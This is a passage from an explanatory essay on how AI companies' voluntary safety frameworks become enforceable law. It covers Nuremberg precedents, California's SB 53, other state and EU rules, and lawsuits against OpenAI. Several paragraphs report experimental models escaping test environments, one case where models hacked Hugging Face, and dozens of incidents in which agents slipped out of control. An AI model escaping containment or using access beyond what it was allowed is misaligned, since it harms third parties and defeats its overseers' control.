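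No company appears to have abandoned its safety framework entirely, since Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. That month, Anthropic's rivals joined it in endorsing outside evaluators in the White House accord. A few months is too short a time to rule out a slower effect, and a company that feels excused by a rival's retreat has little reason to say so.

### Calls to slow down together

In 2026 some company leaders said they would like AI to develop more slowly if others slowed down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January that a somewhat slower pace might be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei went further that autumn. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, and that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI. He also proposed that the United States seek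 a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

In November Amodei outlined principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of the most advanced development. He argued that stopping or pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

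Such a call resembles a safety policy that depends on rivals, because the company will slow down if others have to and may continue until then. The call could be a sincere answer to the problem Anthropic described in version 3, since a law would bind careful and careless developers alike. It could also let a company benefit from a reputation for caution while competing as hard as before. On the day of the White House accord, Basu reports, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, while Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

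A company that means what it says should be willing to give something up before the law requires it, and should support a law strict enough to bind it. In March, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. Amodei's proposals partly answer that criticism. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

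On 30 November Anthropic went beyond calling for others to act and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If Anthropic believed that it alone was about to have a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, its policy may have required a delay. Otherwise the pause was voluntary, which would count against the view that Anthropic had rewritten the policy merely to avoid ever pausing. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training more capable models or using them internally, so it is a weaker restriction than the original pledge. It also gives rivals a chance to win customers, and they can cite Anthropic's own argument from February as a reason not to wait.

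## How unenforced promises become enforceable

A promise that nobody enforces can give a later court or legislature a standard to apply. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg considered two rules that carried no penalties and that several governments had broken. They relied on one to convict twelve German leaders. They found that an admiral had broken the other, but did not base his sentence on it.

### Two rules at Nuremberg

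In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact created no court and set no penalty. Japan broke it in Manchuria in 1931 and Italy broke it in Ethiopia in 1935, but it still bound 63 states when Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

The tribunal tried leading Nazis for crimes against peace, which mainly meant planning and waging aggressive war. The victorious powers had written this crime into the tribunal's charter in August 1945, after the war in Europe had ended. Defence lawyers objected that nobody should be punished under a law that did not exist when he acted. They argued that the pact had made aggressive war illegal for states, much as breaking a contract is illegal, but not a crime for individuals. According to the legal scholar Kirsten Sellars, Hermann Jahrreiss, who defended General Alfred Jodl, led the most sustained attack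 on the use of the pact. Jahrreiss also argued that the whole system had collapsed before 1939 because states had broken it and nobody had stopped them.

The judges answered that people who plan an illegal war commit a crime. They compared the pact to the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare, which also named no penalties but which courts had long punished soldiers for breaking. They treated the ban on retroactive punishment as a principle of justice, and saw no injustice in punishing men who must have known that they were doing wrong.

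The comparison with the Hague rules is fairly weak, because no court had ever convicted anyone of starting a war. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, defended the result differently in *Nuremberg in Retrospect* (1949). He argued that if those who started the Second World War had been immune, anyone who plotted a third would be immune too. That is a good reason to create a law, but it does not prove that one already existed. The judges were cautious in sentencing Rudolf Hess, the only defendant they convicted solely of crimes against peace and conspiring to commit them. They sent him to prison for life instead of having him hanged.

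The other rule was the 1936 submarine protocol, which required submarines to rescue a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* notes that the German navy had written the protocol's limits into its own regulations before the war. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, still ordered his crews to sink neutral ships without warning in certain zones and not to rescue survivors. His lawyers said that a submarine could not rescue anyone without endangering itself. The judges replied that in that case it had to let the ship pass, and they found him guilty of violating the protocol.

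But the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, according to the text of the judgment on the history site PHDN. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirming that his navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes Dönitz's lawyer as saying that American practice showed what the rule meant, so the German conduct had been legal rather than a breach to be excused. Dönitz received ten years for his other crimes.

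The lack of penalties does not explain why the judges treated the two rules differently. The defence pointed out, in a speech published by Harvard Law School, that the naval powers had left a 1922 proposal for criminal prosecution out of their 1930 submarine treaty. But the Kellogg-Briand Pact contained no penalties either. The accusers had also broken the submarine rule themselves, but that is not enough to explain the difference, because the Soviet Union, which supplied one of the four voting judges, had broken the pact by invading Finland in 1939.

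A better explanation is how openly governments broke each rule. Those that started wars in the 1930s usually claimed self-defence, which showed they accepted that an unprovoked attack needed an excuse. Germany even staged a fake Polish attack on a radio station the night before it invaded Poland. The British and American navies, by contrast, had made it their policy to use submarines in much the same way as the Germans. Widespread violation is therefore most likely to block punishment when the enforcers have openly done the same thing. Even then, the judges declared that Dönitz had broken the protocol and spared him only the penalty for doing so.

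Power mattered at least as much. Nobody tried Soviet leaders for invading Finland, and the Allies could try German leaders only because Germany had lost. A German leader in 1939 would probably have thought the chance of punishment (q in the first section's decision rule) very small. The judgment came seven years after the invasion of Poland, about the same delay as in that section's example.

When a rule is vague, courts have to work out what it covers. The lawyer Roger Clark found that negotiators in 1945, and again decades later, had to decide whether to define the crime of aggression in detail or leave much of it to the judges. Lawmakers who want to enforce AI companies' promises face a similar choice, and California mostly left the details to the companies.

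### How safety frameworks became law in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe, among other things,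 how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law does not set the thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before they voted, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

The voluntary promises clearly influenced the law. The legislature wrote in it that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the bill codifies voluntary commitments, and links to the ones companies made in Seoul. Anthropic supported the bill in a letter to legislators, arguing that it would formalize what several companies already did. It warned that without the bill,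 developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete.

That argument helps explain how a voluntary promise can lead to a binding one. A company that already pays for safety tests loses little when a law requires them, and it gains if the law makes its rivals pay too. Legislators can also point to existing practice when others call the requirements unworkable. Business groups still said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

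The promises also seem to have limited what legislators could require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 leaves out the Seoul promise that would have been hardest for companies to keep, which was to hold back a model whose risks are too high. But it adds duties that the Seoul text lacked, such as reporting serious incidents to the state and protecting employees who report dangers. In terms of the decision rule, legislators raised the chance of discovery (p) and added a penalty (F).

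It is harder to say whether California would have passed a similar law without the voluntary frameworks. CSIS attributes the similarity between the rules to "coevolution", because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in writing them. The frameworks were one of several influences on the law, along with a 2023 executive order by President Biden that supplied its computing threshold.

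### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026. Both bills were initially quite different from California's SB 53 but became more like it. An early version of New York's would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models and required outside audits, but legislators removed both provisions. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. Illinois kept the audit requirement, and its law is the first to have one, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

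The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce severe risks, report incidents and protect their systems. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

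| | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protection | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Optional | No | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Required, with exceptions | Yes | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, 2025 | Optional, but companies must disclose it | Yes | 15 days |
| New York, 2025 | Optional, but companies must disclose it | No | 72 hours |
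| Illinois, 2026 | Required | Yes | 15 days |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code keeps a version of the promise that the American legislators dropped. Its signatories commit not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, and the Commission can question that judgment.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and others, defends California's lighter approach. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and then checks what they report. If legislators had written detailed rules in 2025, they might have locked in the wrong ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed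 rules can. This approach works only if the state can check what companies report and acts when they break their own rules.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model escapes human oversight. The EU's voluntary code lists the same four, so OpenAI had taken categories from that code and put them into a document that California could enforce.

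In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies could choose their own rules but then had to follow them.

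OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework included no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its framework assessments and their results when it releases a new model. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its other assessments covered the same risks. That would be easier to argue for cyberattacks, where it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, than for loss of control. No court has ruled on the allegation, and only the attorney general can bring a case under this part of the law.

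The dispute is still much more precise than most arguments about voluntary promises, because anyone can read what OpenAI promised and check its reports for the tiers.

### Suing companies over what they said

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. A loss of control, for instance, now counts only if it causes death or injury.

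On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial.

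In an unfair competition suit, the state can rely on promises that no AI law covers. A company has no general duty to publish assurances about its test environment, but if it publishes a false one, that may count as deception. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

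At that rate, it would take 400 penalties to match SB 53's maximum for one violation, but the penalties can add up. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted brochures and other communications as separate violations.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This resembles the argument that helped Dönitz, except that the American navy had done what it accused him of, whereas California does not train AI models. Similar failures at other companies might still persuade a judge to impose a smaller penalty, or the state to write a rule for everyone. OpenAI had already asked California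 in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The federal government has a similar power through the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena only demands information, and the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

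The FTC has turned voluntary promises into enforceable ones before. In the 1990s no general American law required websites to have a privacy policy, but many published one to reassure visitors. In 1998 the FTC accused the web host GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used people's information, and the company settled. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The first promise was easy for Facebook to make, and the large penalty came only after it had also broken the formal order from the 2011 settlement.

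Public Citizen and other nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block continued development of the most advanced models. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

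Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property, though organizations can sometimes meet this requirement by showing what they spent in response. The nonprofits also want a court to stop a whole line of research, which goes much further than making a company keep its promises. A warning is also not a promise, and if judges used candid warnings as evidence against the company leaders who gave them, leaders would have a strong reason to stop.

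### Whether companies will promise less

Once a court can punish broken promises, every specific commitment could lead to a lawsuit. Companies may respond by promising less. As the threat of enforcement over privacy policies grew, many companies had lawyers write long policies that reserved broad rights and promised users very little.

A company can limit the risk by keeping two documents. OpenAI has two, and so does Anthropic, which published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can then make a modest promise in the document that the state enforces and a more ambitious one in the document that it can change freely. This would be a form of decoupling, but there are also innocent reasons to keep two documents. A legal document has to follow the statute's list of topics, and a company may want to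 try stricter safeguards without risking a fine each time one fails.

The evidence that companies weaken their promises when the law makes them enforceable is still weak. OpenAI's compliance document apparently promised more about loss of control than its voluntary one did, and OpenAI is accused of ignoring that stronger promise. Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but that pledge was in its voluntary policy, and Anthropic gave reasons other than the law. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added conditions about their rivals in early 2025, before California had passed the law.

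SB 53 also makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu found that companies had failed to clearly identify most of the commitments they weakened, so even this modest duty could change what outsiders learn. The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

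The surest remedy for promises that require little is for the government to write the standards itself. Two days after Bonta's suit, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, not the companies, set minimum standards and require independent testing. It also recommended giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown, which recalls the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. These are only recommendations, and the legislature may weaken them as it weakened SB 53, but they fit Floridi's description of iterative soft law. The promises alone did not lead to the proposals, since the governor's office also cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments.

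### Small penalties and federal pre-emption

Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. The lower figure is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least €15 million. If releasing a model a month early would bring in $50 million, a company would gain by skipping a test that delayed release by a month, even if it were certain to pay California's maximum penalty.

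One advantage of small penalties is that they give companies little reason to cut back their promises. Suppose a company makes 20 specific commitments and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. If it paid the maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation, it could expect to pay 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $1 million a year. Deleting half the commitments would save $500,000 a year, which might not be worth the criticism. A suit under the unfair competition law could be far more expensive, so it is a stronger deterrent but also gives companies more reason to promise less.

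SB 53 may influence companies more by exposing violations than by fining them. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers raise the chance that somebody discovers a violation, and a court's finding would probably damage a company's reputation more than a journalist's accusation would. However, the incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records law. The public will see only anonymized yearly summaries, the first due in 2027.

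The federal government may also block the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the state law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could therefore end in a contract whose terms take precedence over SB 53.

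Federal pre-emption would not necessarily weaken the rules. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. According to CSIS, the draft also adopts the main elements of those laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that it requires an independent assessment, which California's law does not. The centre expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard of California, New York and Illinois wherever their models are used, so the states may set a national standard before Congress agrees on one.

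If Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, companies would no longer have to publish a framework or report incidents to a state. The FTC could still pursue them for deception, and states might keep their general consumer protection laws, depending on how Congress worded the suspension. But those laws mainly punish a company for saying something false, so a developer could avoid much of the risk by saying less about safety.
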